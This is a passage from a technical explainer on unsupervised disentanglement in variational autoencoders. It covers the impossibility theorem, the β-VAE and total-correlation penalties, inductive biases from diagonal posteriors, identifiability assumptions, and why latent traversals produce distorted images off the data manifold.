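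A component that takes one of ten values can match digit identity well, but without one, digit identity tends to spread across several continuous components. A line is a poor way to arrange ten categories with no natural order, since each digit can have at most two neighbours. In Pastrana's row that ran from 6 through 8 to 3, neighbouring digits have similar shapes. Opening the upper right of an 8 gives something like a 6, and opening its left side gives something like a 3. A viewer might reasonably describe that component as controlling which part of the 8 is open, but that description would make little sense for a 1 or a 7.

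## Why would a component line up with one attribute when no labels are given?

Models trained without labels repeatedly learn components for slant, thickness and width, although the training objective has no term for these attributes. The objective rewards accurate reconstruction and a code close to the prior, and a code that mixes slant with thickness can score equally well on both.

### The rotated code

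The clinic in the earlier example relied on a component a = (s + t)/√2, which mixes slant s and thickness t. The second component was b = (s − t)/√2. If s and t are independent standard Gaussians, we can't distinguish the pair (a, b) from the pair (s, t), however many images we have.

The pairs (s, t) and (a, b) have the same distribution. The density of (s, t) is (1/2π) exp(−(s² + t²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre. Squaring and adding the formulas for a and b gives a² + b² = s² + t², so the mixing moves every code around the centre without changing its distance from it. The density of (a, b) is therefore the same function.

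The two pairs also give the same images. If a decoder D draws a digit from s and t, a second decoder can undo the mixing first:

D′(a, b) = D( (a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2 )

A digit with s = 1 and t = 0 has a and b both equal to about 0.71. D′ recovers s = 1 and t = 0 from these values and draws the same digit as D. But raising a by 1 while holding b fixed increases both slant and thickness by 0.71.

More data does not help distinguish the two models, because both predict the same images with the same probabilities. The VAE's objective, in its ideal form, does not distinguish them either. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius proved in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that rotating the code leaves this objective unchanged if the prior is the same in every direction and the encoder and decoder rotate to match. They concluded that likelihood-based methods with such a prior cannot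 be said to be designed for disentanglement.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Changing the prior does not remove the problem. If slant and thickness were uniformly distributed over a square, a 45-degree rotation would push the corners outside it, so the rotated pair would be detectable. But other ways of mixing the two would not be. Locatello and colleagues proved this for any number of components d greater than one. Let the components of z be independent, so that their joint density is the product of their separate densities. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the set of possible codes onto itself, with two properties:

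- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every z. Changing any one component of z therefore changes every component of f(z).

The proof builds f in four steps:

1. Replace each component by the share of its distribution that lies below it, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each uniform value to the matching value of a standard Gaussian.
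3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries.
4. Reverse steps 2 and 1.

For example, suppose slant and thickness are uniform between 0 and 1, and the matrix is the one that produced a and b. A digit at (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0) after step 2, (0.71, 0.71) after step 3 and (0.76, 0.76) after step 4. A digit at (0.50, 0.50) ends where it started. Raising slant alone from 0.50 to 0.84 therefore raises both new components from 0.50 to 0.76.

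Suppose a method finds a code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. Another world, whose true factors are f(z), would contain the same images in the same proportions. The method uses only the images, so it would return the same code there, and that code would be completely entangled with respect to f(z). The theorem therefore shows that no method that lacks labels can disentangle every dataset generated from independent factors, even with unlimited data. Locatello and colleagues contrast this with learning from labels, where even simple nearest-neighbour methods converge on the right answer as the amount of data grows.

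The theorem does not rule out success on particular datasets. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, by the same researchers (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), points out that the theorem takes no account of the structure that real data may have. A method might naturally settle on z rather than f(z), but only if it prefers some codes over others and the preferred codes match the true factors of the dataset. Locatello and colleagues call such preferences inductive biases and ask researchers to state which ones their methods rely on.

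The theorem covers only independent factors, although the paper suggests that a similar result is likely for dependent ones. The paper credits Hyvärinen and Pajunen with similar results in 1999 for the related problem of recovering independent signals after a nonlinear mixture. It adds an explicit recipe for codes that are completely entangled with the true one.

### What the penalties favour

The β-VAE was the first widely used attempt to supply a helpful bias. Higgins and colleagues multiplied the divergence penalty by a weight β greater than 1, so that training maximises

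E[log p(x|z)] − β KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

"beta-VAE: Learning Basic Visual Concepts with a Constrained Variational Framework" derives its training objective from a constrained problem: reconstruct the images as well as possible while keeping the divergence from the prior below a fixed limit. The hypothesis was that a tight limit would force the network to find the most efficient code, and that this code would be disentangled if the data had independent factors. The weight on the divergence was 5 for images of chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for celebrity photographs.

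The penalty combines two quantities. For any image and code, log[q(z|x)/p(z)] equals log[q(z|x)/q(z)] + log[q(z)/p(z)], where q(z) is the aggregate posterior. Averaging over codes and images gives

E[KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )] = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and code, so penalising it reduces how much information the code holds about the image. The other term pulls the aggregate posterior towards the prior, whose components are independent. Raising β strengthens both effects. When β is high, encoding fine detail adds more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error, so the reconstructed images are blurry.

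Kim and Mnih argued that a heavier penalty on information may be neither necessary nor desirable. Their FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts a penalty on the total correlation instead:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) − γ KL( q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ) )

Here γ sets the strength of the new penalty, and ∏ q(zⱼ) is the distribution the codes would have if each component kept its own distribution but were independent of the rest. Calculating the total correlation exactly would mean going through the whole dataset for every code, so Kim and Mnih estimate it. They take a batch of codes and randomly shuffle each component's values separately across the images, which destroys any dependence between components. They then train a classifier to tell real codes from shuffled ones. The better it does, the larger the estimated total correlation. The estimates were consistently too low, but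 the true total correlation still fell during training.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the divergence of the aggregate posterior further, into the total correlation and a separate divergence for each component. Their β-TCVAE weights the total correlation by β and every other term by 1, which is equivalent to the FactorVAE objective with γ = β − 1. They estimate the total correlation from batches of codes with a formula that is biased but needs no classifier.

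Both models lose less reconstruction accuracy than a β-VAE does. On dSprites, Kim and Mnih's best FactorVAE setting averaged about 0.82 on their disentanglement score, against 0.73 for the best β-VAE setting, with a reconstruction error of about 45 for each. Neither model reliably captured shape. They also used 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 computer-drawn scenes that vary in the object's shape, size and colour, the colours of the floor and wall, and the viewing angle. The best average scores there were similar, and FactorVAE's reconstruction error was only about 1.5% lower.

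These penalties do not fully explain why a component would line up with slant. Rotating a code does not change how much information it carries, or how far the aggregate posterior is from a standard Gaussian. Rotation can change total correlation. If the codes are spread evenly over a square, for example, a 45-degree rotation makes the components dependent, since a code at the extreme of one diagonal has to be at the middle of the other. A total correlation penalty would therefore be lower when the components line up with the sides of the square than when they line up with its diagonals. However, the rest of the objective pulls the codes towards a standard Gaussian, for which total correlation is zero under every rotation.

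### How noise in the code picks out directions

Rolínek and his colleagues found that a VAE favors some directions for its components over others because of a design choice probably made for convenience. The encoder outputs a standard deviation for each component but no correlations between them, so the noise added to one component is independent of the noise added to the others. This is called a diagonal posterior because all the off-diagonal entries of its covariance matrix are zero.

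Suppose one component changes the image by p per unit, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and another changes it by q. If their posterior standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂, the noise adds about p²σ₁² + q²σ₂² to the squared reconstruction error. Training could reduce this error by shrinking both standard deviations, but the divergence penalty contains −log σ₁ − log σ₂, which grows as they shrink. At a fixed penalty, the product σ₁σ₂ is therefore a constant, c. The best choice gives less noise to the component with the larger effect and adds an error of 2pqc.

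Suppose the first component is slant, the second is thickness, and they change the image in perpendicular directions, meaning that the pixel-by-pixel products of the two changes add up to zero. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, each new component has a squared effect of (p² + q²)/2, and the smallest added error becomes (p² + q²)c. The table gives the errors in multiples of c.

| Effect of slant (p) | Effect of thickness (q) | Error with separate components | Error with mixed components |
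|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 26 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 |

The separated code in the top row can store slant precisely and thickness roughly, but the mixed code cannot, because both of its components strongly affect slant. In a similar example from Rolínek and colleagues, which uses a decoder with two inputs and three outputs, a 45-degree rotation raises the smallest error from 24.5 to 52.4.

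More generally, they proved that this part of the objective is lowest when the decoder's components change the image in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) also finds perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the data varies most, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, later proved that a simplified VAE with a linear encoder and decoder selects the PCA directions exactly. The result is weaker for ordinary, nonlinear networks, where the directions tend to be perpendicular locally, around each image.

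A vertical pen stroke shows why components that change the image in perpendicular directions might suit handwriting. Thickening the stroke adds ink along both edges. Slanting it to the right adds ink to the right edge of the upper half and removes it from the left edge, with the reverse in the lower half. The products of the two changes at each pixel sum to zero, so the changes are perpendicular. Real digits have curves and crossings, where the products only partly cancel.

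This explanation fails when two attributes have equal effects, as in the bottom row of the table, because every rotation of them is then equally good. In the linear case, Rolínek and colleagues therefore require each direction to have a different strength. Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites nearly violate this requirement, since moving a shape sideways changes about as many pixels as moving it up. Kim and Mnih's models still separated the two, so something else probably favored that separation. One possible reason is that the positions fill a square, and coordinates measured along its sides have lower total correlation than coordinates measured along its diagonals.

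Rolínek and colleagues tested the role of the diagonal posterior by training a β-VAE without it. The encoder could also output correlations, so its noise could tilt to fit any rotation of the code. The table shows a disentanglement score for dSprites, which is higher when one component is much more informative about a factor than any other component. It also shows how far the decoder's directions are from perpendicular on MNIST, where zero is ideal.

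| Model | dSprites: disentanglement | MNIST: distance from perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | – |
| VAE | 0.21 | 1.59 |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 0.12 | 1.93 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.83 |
| Random decoder | – | 2.11 |

The β-VAE's penalty was evidently not enough on its own. Chen and colleagues had credited the model's success to the total correlation hidden in that penalty, but the β-VAE with correlated noise had the same penalty and its score fell almost to that of a plain autoencoder. An extra penalty on total correlation might still help once the diagonal posterior has favoured certain directions. On MNIST, the VAE's directions were closer to perpendicular than those of the other models, but still much closer to random than to the ideal, so the effect explains only part of what a VAE learns from handwriting.

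### Small changes to the images, different components

If VAEs follow the directions of greatest local variation, their success on a dataset depends on whether the true factors lie along those directions. Zietlow and colleagues tested this by altering the images without changing the factors.

They trained a β-VAE many times and picked a well-disentangled run and a badly entangled one. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image so that the images became easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one. No pixel could change by more than 0.1 in dSprites or 0.175 in 3D Shapes, presumably on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each picture still showed the same object with the same size, colour and position. They trained models from scratch on the altered images, and others on images with random noise of the same maximum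 size.

The table gives the average mutual information gap on 3D Shapes over ten runs. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when each factor has one clearly dominant component.

| Model | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

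All four VAEs did much worse on the altered images, although random noise did not hurt them. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which is not a VAE and learns from the order of images in a sequence, was unaffected. This suggests that the factors were still recoverable and that the alteration had removed something only the VAEs relied on. Retuning the models did not help much. A much stronger penalty raised the scores somewhat, but only once the models had begun to drop factors from the code.

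The results for dSprites are harder to interpret because random noise also lowered the β-VAE's score. The score fell from 0.23 to 0.07 with the targeted patterns and to 0.14 with random noise. FactorVAE scored lower with random noise (0.16) than with the targeted patterns (0.20). Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites images vary so little that noise can hide the weaker factors, such as orientation.

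People would presumably describe the experiment's altered and original scenes with the same words. The models arranged their codes differently because they respond to variation in pixels, and faint patterns can redirect that variation. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether photographs and other real data share the original datasets' helpful structure.

### Random seed against choice of method

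A method with a strong enough bias should reach the same code every time. Locatello and colleagues tested six methods: the β-VAE; FactorVAE; β-TCVAE; two versions of DIP-VAE, which matches the covariance of the codes to that of the prior; and AnnealedVAE, which gradually relaxes the limit on divergence. They trained each method at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds on seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. A seed fixes the network's initial weights and the other random choices made in training. The datasets were dSprites, three versions of it with random colours or backgrounds, 3D Shapes, a set of cars and a set of toys. All the models had ten components and the same architecture.

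They found that the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%. No method was consistently best, and a lucky run with a poor penalty strength often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one.

We would expect this if several arrangements of the code scored almost equally well on the objective. Zietlow and colleagues interpret the variation between runs this way, and their changes to the images worked by changing which arrangement scored best. The 37% depends on the six strengths that Locatello and colleagues chose in advance, so it is not a fixed property of these methods. They note that some models might have done better with other strengths.

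In the experiments, the penalties generally reduced the total correlation of codes sampled from the posteriors, as intended. But the total correlation of the posterior means, which researchers usually take as the code, generally rose as the penalty grew stronger. DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlation between the means, was the exception. Inactive components may partly explain the rise. Their means barely vary, but total correlation ignores scale, so even tiny variations count if they are correlated. In a sampled code, noise masks those variations.

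Because runs differ, a user would want to keep the good ones. Locatello and colleagues took the penalty strengths that had worked best on one dataset and used them on another. The resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials when they kept the same score, and in 54.9% when they also changed the score. In their 2020 commentary, they recommend studying settings with a few labels or other weak supervision, such as knowing that certain images share a factor. Their longer paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), extended the experiments to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions.

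### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Other researchers have asked which assumptions would rule out the theorem's alternative codes. They call factors identifiable if the distribution of the images determines them, usually up to their order and a rescaling of each.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) obtains identifiability by assuming that the factors are independent, that at most one of them is Gaussian, and that the decoder is locally orthogonal, which means that different factors change each image in perpendicular directions. This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although the paper presents it as a direct challenge. The theorem applies when the decoder is unrestricted, and it shows that a guarantee needs assumptions about both the model and the data, such as the ones made here.

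Real images meet them only in part:

- **Independence** often fails, as with beards and short hair in photographs of men.
- **At most one Gaussian factor** is plausible for properties with hard limits, such as an object's position in the frame. It is doubtful for properties like slant if they cluster around an average across many writers, and the rotated code at the start of this section is exactly the case it excludes.
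- **Perpendicular effects** are a fair approximation for the slant and thickness of a simple stroke. They fail when two factors change the same pixels in the same way. Turning up a lamp and painting an object a paler colour both brighten the object, so their effects overlap.

*Mechanistic Independence* assumes that every factor is continuous and can vary freely, at least a little, from any combination of factor values. It also assumes that the images lie exactly on the surface that the generator produces, with no noise. It does not require the factors to be statistically independent. Digit identity is not continuous, so MNIST as a whole does not meet these assumptions, although the handwriting style within one digit might.

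Another approach asks for less precise factors. Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, build on an earlier theorem about quantised factors, meaning factors known only by the interval they fall in. The theorem allows the factors to be correlated. It requires that:

- the map from factors to images is smooth and reversible, with a smooth inverse;
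- the factors are continuous, and their possible values form one connected region;
- the density of the factors jumps abruptly at one or more values of each factor, and each jump occurs at the same value whatever the other factors are.

Suppose slants of up to 10 degrees are common in a collection of digits and steeper ones are suddenly much rarer, for thick and thin strokes alike. On a plot of slant against thickness, the jump is a straight line at 10 degrees. A smooth map can bend this line but cannot remove it. With a similar jump in thickness, the lines form a grid, and any smooth code that makes the grid straight again recovers each digit's cell. This reveals whether the slant is above or below 10 degrees, but not whether it is 3 degrees or 8. The alternative codes from the impossibility theorem still exist, but they have kinks at the jumps, so requiring smoothness rules them out.

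Real images may or may not have such jumps. A computer-drawn dataset has them wherever the program ends or changes its range of values. The distribution of slants in handwriting from hundreds of people probably tails off gradually, in which case the theorem would not apply.

Barin Pacela and colleagues turned the theorem into a training penalty called Cliff, which favors steep changes in each component's density that occur at the same place whatever the values of the other components. They tested it on pictures of two balls whose four coordinates had 14 such jumps in total. The average correlation between the recovered and true coordinates, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 71, compared with 61 and 38 for two rival methods. Recovery was incomplete even though the data were designed to satisfy the central assumption. The method that scored 38 assumes that an image is a sum of parts drawn separately,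 which is false when the balls overlap. That assumption would also fail for slant and thickness, since both affect the same strokes.

On 3D Shapes, where the assumption did not clearly hold, Cliff scored 80 out of 100 for disentanglement, against 70 for a β-VAE. However, for each method, Barin Pacela and colleagues ran ten seeds at every setting and selected on the disentanglement score, which requires labels for the true factors. The result shows that Cliff can learn good codes, but someone with only unlabelled images could not have made the same selection.

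A method may also work for reasons that have little to do with its proof of identifiability. SlowVAE assumes that the factors change only occasionally from one video frame to the next, and its factors are identifiable under that assumption. But its score on 3D Shapes fell from 0.53 to 0.13 when Zietlow and colleagues altered the images. They concluded that SlowVAE relied on the same favourable structure in the data as the other VAEs. MNIST consists of separate images, so it contains no information about how factors change between frames.

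### Independent factors and human concepts

Even if a guarantee held in full, it would apply only to the factors that generated the data, and people may divide the same variation differently. For instance, a program might place objects by choosing a distance and an angle from the centre of the picture. An autoencoder that recovered both perfectly would have no component for "left to right", because each component would change horizontal and vertical position together.

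The independent causes of variation in real handwriting may not be visible attributes. Suppose that writers differ independently in how fast they write and how hard they press, and that faster writing slants more and leaves a thinner line. If a method recovered speed exactly, varying that component would change the digits' slant and stroke thickness together. A viewer looking for slant would call the component entangled, even though it matches a true factor.

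## Why do some traversals produce distorted or impossible images?

During training, a VAE's decoder receives only codes sampled from the posteriors of real images. A latent traversal creates new codes, some of which may lie far from the code of any real image. The decoder still outputs a full image for these codes, but it may be a smudge, two digits on top of each other or an empty frame.

Real images take up a small, often curved part of the space of all possible pixel values. This part is called the data manifold. The codes of real images take up a corresponding part of code space. Codes outside that part are off-manifold, and a traversal can reach them in several ways.

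### Values beyond the training range

The most obvious cause is setting a component to a value outside the range it took on the training data. Suppose the posterior means of a slant component run from −3 to 3 and someone sets it to 6. The decoder wasn't trained on such values, so it may go on shearing the strokes until they break up, or the image may stop changing. Values outside the range don't always distort the image, however. InfoGAN's digits stayed readable at twice the training range.

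Unfamiliar input can also produce a clean image that is wrong. In *Morpho-MNIST*, Castro, Tan and colleagues (2019) wrote software that measures a digit's stroke thickness by finding the centre line of the strokes and doubling its average distance from the nearest edge. They mixed ordinary digits with artificially thinned and thickened ones, and trained an autoencoder with a ten-number code only on digits with strokes thinner than 3 pixels. When they gave it thicker digits, it consistently redrew them with thinner strokes, as if it had moved them partway back towards the training digits.

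This experiment used unfamiliar images rather than altered codes, so it is indirect evidence about traversals. But it suggests that if someone pushed a thickness component past its training values, the strokes might stop thickening without any distortion to show that the component was out of range.

### Gaps between groups of codes

The decoder may have had just as little training on values in the middle of the range. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (Dutta, Amballa and colleagues, 2025) describes "prior holes", regions where the prior is high but the aggregate posterior is low. *dp VAEs* (Bhalodia, Lee and Elhabian, 2019) calls these regions pockets and also describes leaks, where real images have codes that the prior makes very unlikely. A traversal over a fixed range can pass through pockets and miss the real images whose codes lie in leaks.

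Gaps form because accurate reconstruction requires different-looking images to have separate codes, while the divergence penalty limits how far the codes can spread. In *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, Kalinin (2026) analysed a simplified VAE in which every image of a class is identical. With ideal training, each component has mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset, like the prior, but the codes can still form separate clusters.

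For example, suppose half the images show the digit 0, with codes centred on −0.96, and half show the digit 1, with codes centred on 0.96. Each group has a standard deviation of 0.28, so the overall mean is 0 and the variance is 0.96² + 0.28² = 1. But at 0 the prior's density is about 0.4, its maximum, while the aggregate posterior's density is about 0.004. A traversal with the grid −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5, 3 puts its middle image in this gap.

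If training minimises squared error, the best image for any code is an average of the images that could have produced it, weighted by their probabilities. At code 0 the two digits are equally probable, so the decoder outputs a faint ring with a faint bar through it. The blend is noticeable only between about −0.09 and 0.09, where neither digit has a probability above 90%. About 7% of codes drawn from the prior fall in that range, compared with less than 0.1% of the codes of real images.

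A continuous decoder can't jump from a 0 to a 1, so it has to output something in between. More emphasis on reconstruction narrows the strip of latent space where this happens, but only slowly. In Kalinin's analysis, the strip's width shrinks roughly with the logarithm of that emphasis.

Bhalodia and colleagues tested whether codes from such gaps decode to worse images. They drew codes from the prior, kept those with the lowest density under the aggregate posterior, and decoded them. They scored the images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated with real images using features from an image-recognition network; lower scores are better. The table gives the results for MNIST, including versions of the models with a learned prior. InfoVAE is a VAE with an extra penalty on the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior.

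| Model | Ordinary samples | Low-density samples | Learned prior: ordinary | Learned prior: low-density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 137.4 | 165.0 | 129.0 | 153.1 |
| β-TCVAE | 149.8 | 200.3 | 133.3 | 133.1 |
| FactorVAE | 130.5 | 191.2 | 120.8 | 121.3 |
| InfoVAE | 128.7 | 133.2 | 110.1 | 110.5 |

With the standard prior, the low-density digits were clearly worse for every model except InfoVAE. The pattern did not hold for celebrity photographs, where the two scores differed by less than five points and the plain VAE's low-density faces scored slightly better. The evidence for faces is visual. Straight paths between the codes of two faces passed through images with too many teeth, noise, or odd shadows around the hair. Because those paths changed many components at once, they show that the code space has bad regions but not that any particular component causes the distortions.

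*Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space* (2026) measured a related effect in five MNIST VAEs with ten components. One procedure sorted codes into ten groups by position, and another sorted the decoded images into ten groups by resemblance to prototypes. Agreement between the two was 0.77 for codes sampled from the posteriors of test images, but 0.53 for codes drawn from the prior. A code's position therefore predicts the decoded image less well when the code doesn't come from a real image.

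A generator can also produce bad images from codes within its training range. Kim and Mnih trained InfoWGAN-GP, a more stable version of InfoGAN, on dSprites, with four continuous codes and one code that took three values. Even in the best run, the model learned only the scale of the shapes, and some images in its traversals were blank. They concluded that the model did not work well for all the codes its prior allows. A GAN's generator trains on codes drawn directly from the prior, so a mismatch between the prior and the codes of real images can't explain the blank images, and the generator must have failed to learn part of its training range.

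### Combinations that never occur

A traversal can leave the manifold even when each component's value is ordinary, because components can depend on each other. Suppose components u and v are Gaussian across the dataset, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. About 5% of values lie at least two standard deviations from the mean, so neither u = 2 nor v = −2 is unusual on its own. But the two almost never occur together, because v is nearly always high when u is high.

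The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre, relative to how much the data varies in that direction. In the direction where u rises and v falls equally, the variance is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The ordinary squared distance of (2, −2) from the centre is 2² + 2² = 8, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 8/0.1 = 80, which puts it about 8.9 standard deviations out. If the codes follow a joint Gaussian, about four in a billion billion lie at least that far out. The point (2, 2) is just as far from the centre in ordinary distance, but the variance in its direction is 1.9, so it lies only 2.1 standard deviations out.

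The table follows a traversal that starts from an image at (2, 2) and lowers v while u stays at 2.

| Value of v | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Standard deviations from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 21.1 | 4.6 |
| −1 | 45.3 | 6.7 |
| −2 | 80.0 | 8.9 |

Among images with u = 2, v has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. When u = 2, the decoder was therefore trained mostly on values of v between about 0.9 and 2.7. If both components rise with stroke thickness, the last code in the table combines a value typical of thick strokes with one typical of thin strokes, and training did not determine what image the decoder should produce from that combination.

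Penalizing total correlation does not reliably prevent these distortions. In Locatello and colleagues' experiments, the penalties generally made the dimensions of the posterior means more dependent on one another, and most traversals start from those means.

A decoder may distort a combination of features that exists in reality because its training images happened to include few or no examples of it. For instance, if nearly every bearded man in a set of photographs has short hair, the decoder may draw a beard with long hair badly.

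### Curved regions

Uncorrelated components can still depend on each other. Kalinin trained VAEs with two components on randomly rotated handwritten digits. The codes for 0, 1 and 8 formed rings, and at the centre of each ring the decoder produced an average of all the orientations. When points are spread evenly around a ring, their two coordinates have zero correlation, so checking the correlations would not have revealed the problem.

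Suppose the ring has a radius of 1.41, as Kalinin's analysis predicts for an ideal ring, and a traversal starts at (1, 1). Lowering the first component to −1 moves the code to (−1, 1), which is also on the ring. Halfway along, the code is (0, 1), well inside the ring. The row would begin and end with clear digits and have a poorer one in the middle.

Longer moves can produce worse images. These three digits look much the same upside down, so rotating one by half a turn returned its code almost to where it started. Images a quarter-turn apart therefore lay on opposite sides of the ring, 2.7 to 2.8 units apart, and a straight line between them runs close to the centre. Along that line, a 1 would blur and then re-form at a right angle instead of turning steadily.

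In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) followed a straight line between two codes for points on a double helix, two strands winding around each other. The resulting points jumped from one strand to the other and back. In a model of the computer-drawn scenes in 3D Shapes, a straight path produced blurry, unrealistic shadows halfway along, while a path that followed the codes of scenes in the dataset did not.

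### Blur from a strong penalty

A heavy divergence penalty causes a different fault, blurring images even when their codes lie where the data is. The penalty reduces the information in the code, so the posteriors of different images overlap and the decoder outputs an average of the images that share a region of the latent space.

In Kalinin's simplified model, two equally common images become indistinguishable in the code once the penalty weight times the assumed variance of the pixel noise reaches the square of half the distance between them. Doubling the weight therefore merges images up to 1.4 times as far apart.

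Comparing the original image with its reconstruction, before any component is changed, helps tell the two faults apart. If the reconstruction is already blurred, the traversal did not cause the blur, and a different range or path won't fix it. The remedy is a weaker penalty or one that removes less information. If the reconstruction is sharp and the images get worse only as the component changes, the new codes are the more likely cause.

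### How to detect an off-manifold code

One test is to compute the code's density under the aggregate posterior and compare it with the densities at the codes of held-out images, since the value is hard to interpret alone. A cautious user might flag any code whose density falls below the 1st percentile of the held-out densities. Kalinin warns that a density estimated only from posterior means is not the full aggregate posterior, because it omits the noise the encoder adds around each mean.

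The distance to the nearest real codes is simpler to calculate. The components need to be on a common scale, and inactive ones are best left out because dividing by their tiny spread would magnify meaningless differences. A new code is suspect if it is much further from its neighbours than real codes usually are from theirs. Either test would flag (2, −2) in the example above, whereas checking each component against its own range would not.

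Leeb and colleagues decode the new code and re-encode the image to see whether the change remains. They call the result the latent response. Suppose a traversal moves a code (u, v) from (2, 2) to (2, −2), and the decoded image re-encodes to (0, 0), the nearest point on the diagonal where most codes lie. The traversal lowered v by 4, but only half of that change remained after re-encoding, and u fell by 2 although the traversal had not changed it. Decoding and re-encoding pulled the code back towards the data, much as the Morpho-MNIST autoencoder did with thick digits.

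To summarise many such tests, they calculate a number for each pair of components j and k:

M_jk = √( ½ E[ (h_k(z′) − h_k(z))² ] )

Here h_k(z) is the value of component k after decoding and re-encoding the code z, and z′ is the same code with component j replaced by a random value. M_jj is close to 1 if component j is highly informative and its changes persist through decoding and re-encoding, and near 0 if the component is inactive. The factor of ½ is needed because two independent draws from a standard Gaussian have an average squared difference of 2. When j and k are different components, a large M_jk means that changing j also changes k after re-encoding. In one 24-component model of 3D Shapes, changing component 20 altered component 4, but changing component 4 did not alter component 20. If the effects are large and similar in both directions, as they would be for a ring, Leeb and colleagues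 recommend treating the two components as one variable.

The round trip's encoder was trained on real images, so its output for a distorted one may be arbitrary, and a change may survive even though the image looks wrong. In the double-helix example, the response was small where the codes of real points lay but also along the ridges between them, so its size alone was not enough to locate the data. Leeb and colleagues therefore mapped whether responses from neighbouring codes converged, as they do near the data, or moved apart.

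Reconstruction error helps detect whether a real image lies outside the training data. In the Morpho-MNIST experiment, a randomly chosen digit thicker than 3 pixels had an 85% chance of a larger error than a randomly chosen thinner one. A digit classifier's uncertainty had only a 67% chance of being higher for the thicker digit.

### Repairs

Limiting a traversal to the lowest and highest values a component takes in the dataset prevents extreme values, but it ignores dependence between components. In the example, it would still allow v = −2 when u = 2. A better range comes from images whose other components are similar to those of the reference image, which would give roughly 0.9 to 2.7 for v. With many components, there may be too few similar images to estimate the range reliably.

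Another option is to learn the prior. Bhalodia and colleagues add an invertible network that reshapes a standard Gaussian to match the aggregate posterior, and train it together with the encoder and decoder. In the MNIST table, low-density samples then scored about as well as ordinary ones for three of the four models, but not for the plain VAE. A straight path in the Gaussian space becomes a curve in the space of codes, and this curve tends to avoid the gaps.

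Dutta and colleagues instead leave a trained VAE as it is and reweight its prior to

p(z) ∝ e^(−f(z)) p₀(z)

where p₀ is the original Gaussian and f is a learned function that should be high in the gaps. On MNIST, this lowered the FID from 19.3 to 9.2, and to 8.1 with an extra step that favours the more probable samples. These scores aren't comparable with those of Bhalodia and colleagues, whose plain VAE scored 137. As Kalinin points out, changing only the prior makes the gaps less likely to be sampled but does not change what the decoder draws there. For someone making a traversal, such a prior can mark which codes to distrust, but it can't improve their images.

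The third repair is to replace the straight line with a geodesic, the shortest path according to some chosen measure of length. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) gives a common measure, the total change in the decoder's output along the path:

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ ‖ d/dt D(γ(t)) ‖ dt

where γ(t) is the code at time t and D is the decoder. This penalises sudden changes but does not by itself keep the path near real codes. Recent methods add that in different ways:

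- *Quasi Monte Carlo methods enable extremely low-dimensional deep generative models* (2026) lays a grid over a code with two components and assigns a high cost to steps from dense regions into sparse ones.
- *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) begins with the shortest route through a network that links neighbouring real codes, and then refines it.
- Hartwig, Sassen and colleagues (2025), in *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds*, train a network to move noisy codes back to where the data lies. They then treat the path as a chain of points joined by springs, and let the chain relax while every point stays close to that region. They illustrate the method with images of a letter A that varies in rotation and size.

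Optimising the path is not always worth the extra work. For a model of laser pulses, *Learning a Latent Pulse Shape Interface for Photoinjector Laser Systems* (2026) found that straight paths were nearly as good as optimised ones. *Aligning the Unseen in Attributed Graphs* (2026) found that lengths measured along straight lines correlated extremely well with geodesic distances in VAEs. This is weaker evidence, because two paths can have similar lengths even if one passes through a few bad images. If a gap completely separates the classes at the two ends, no path can avoid crossing it.

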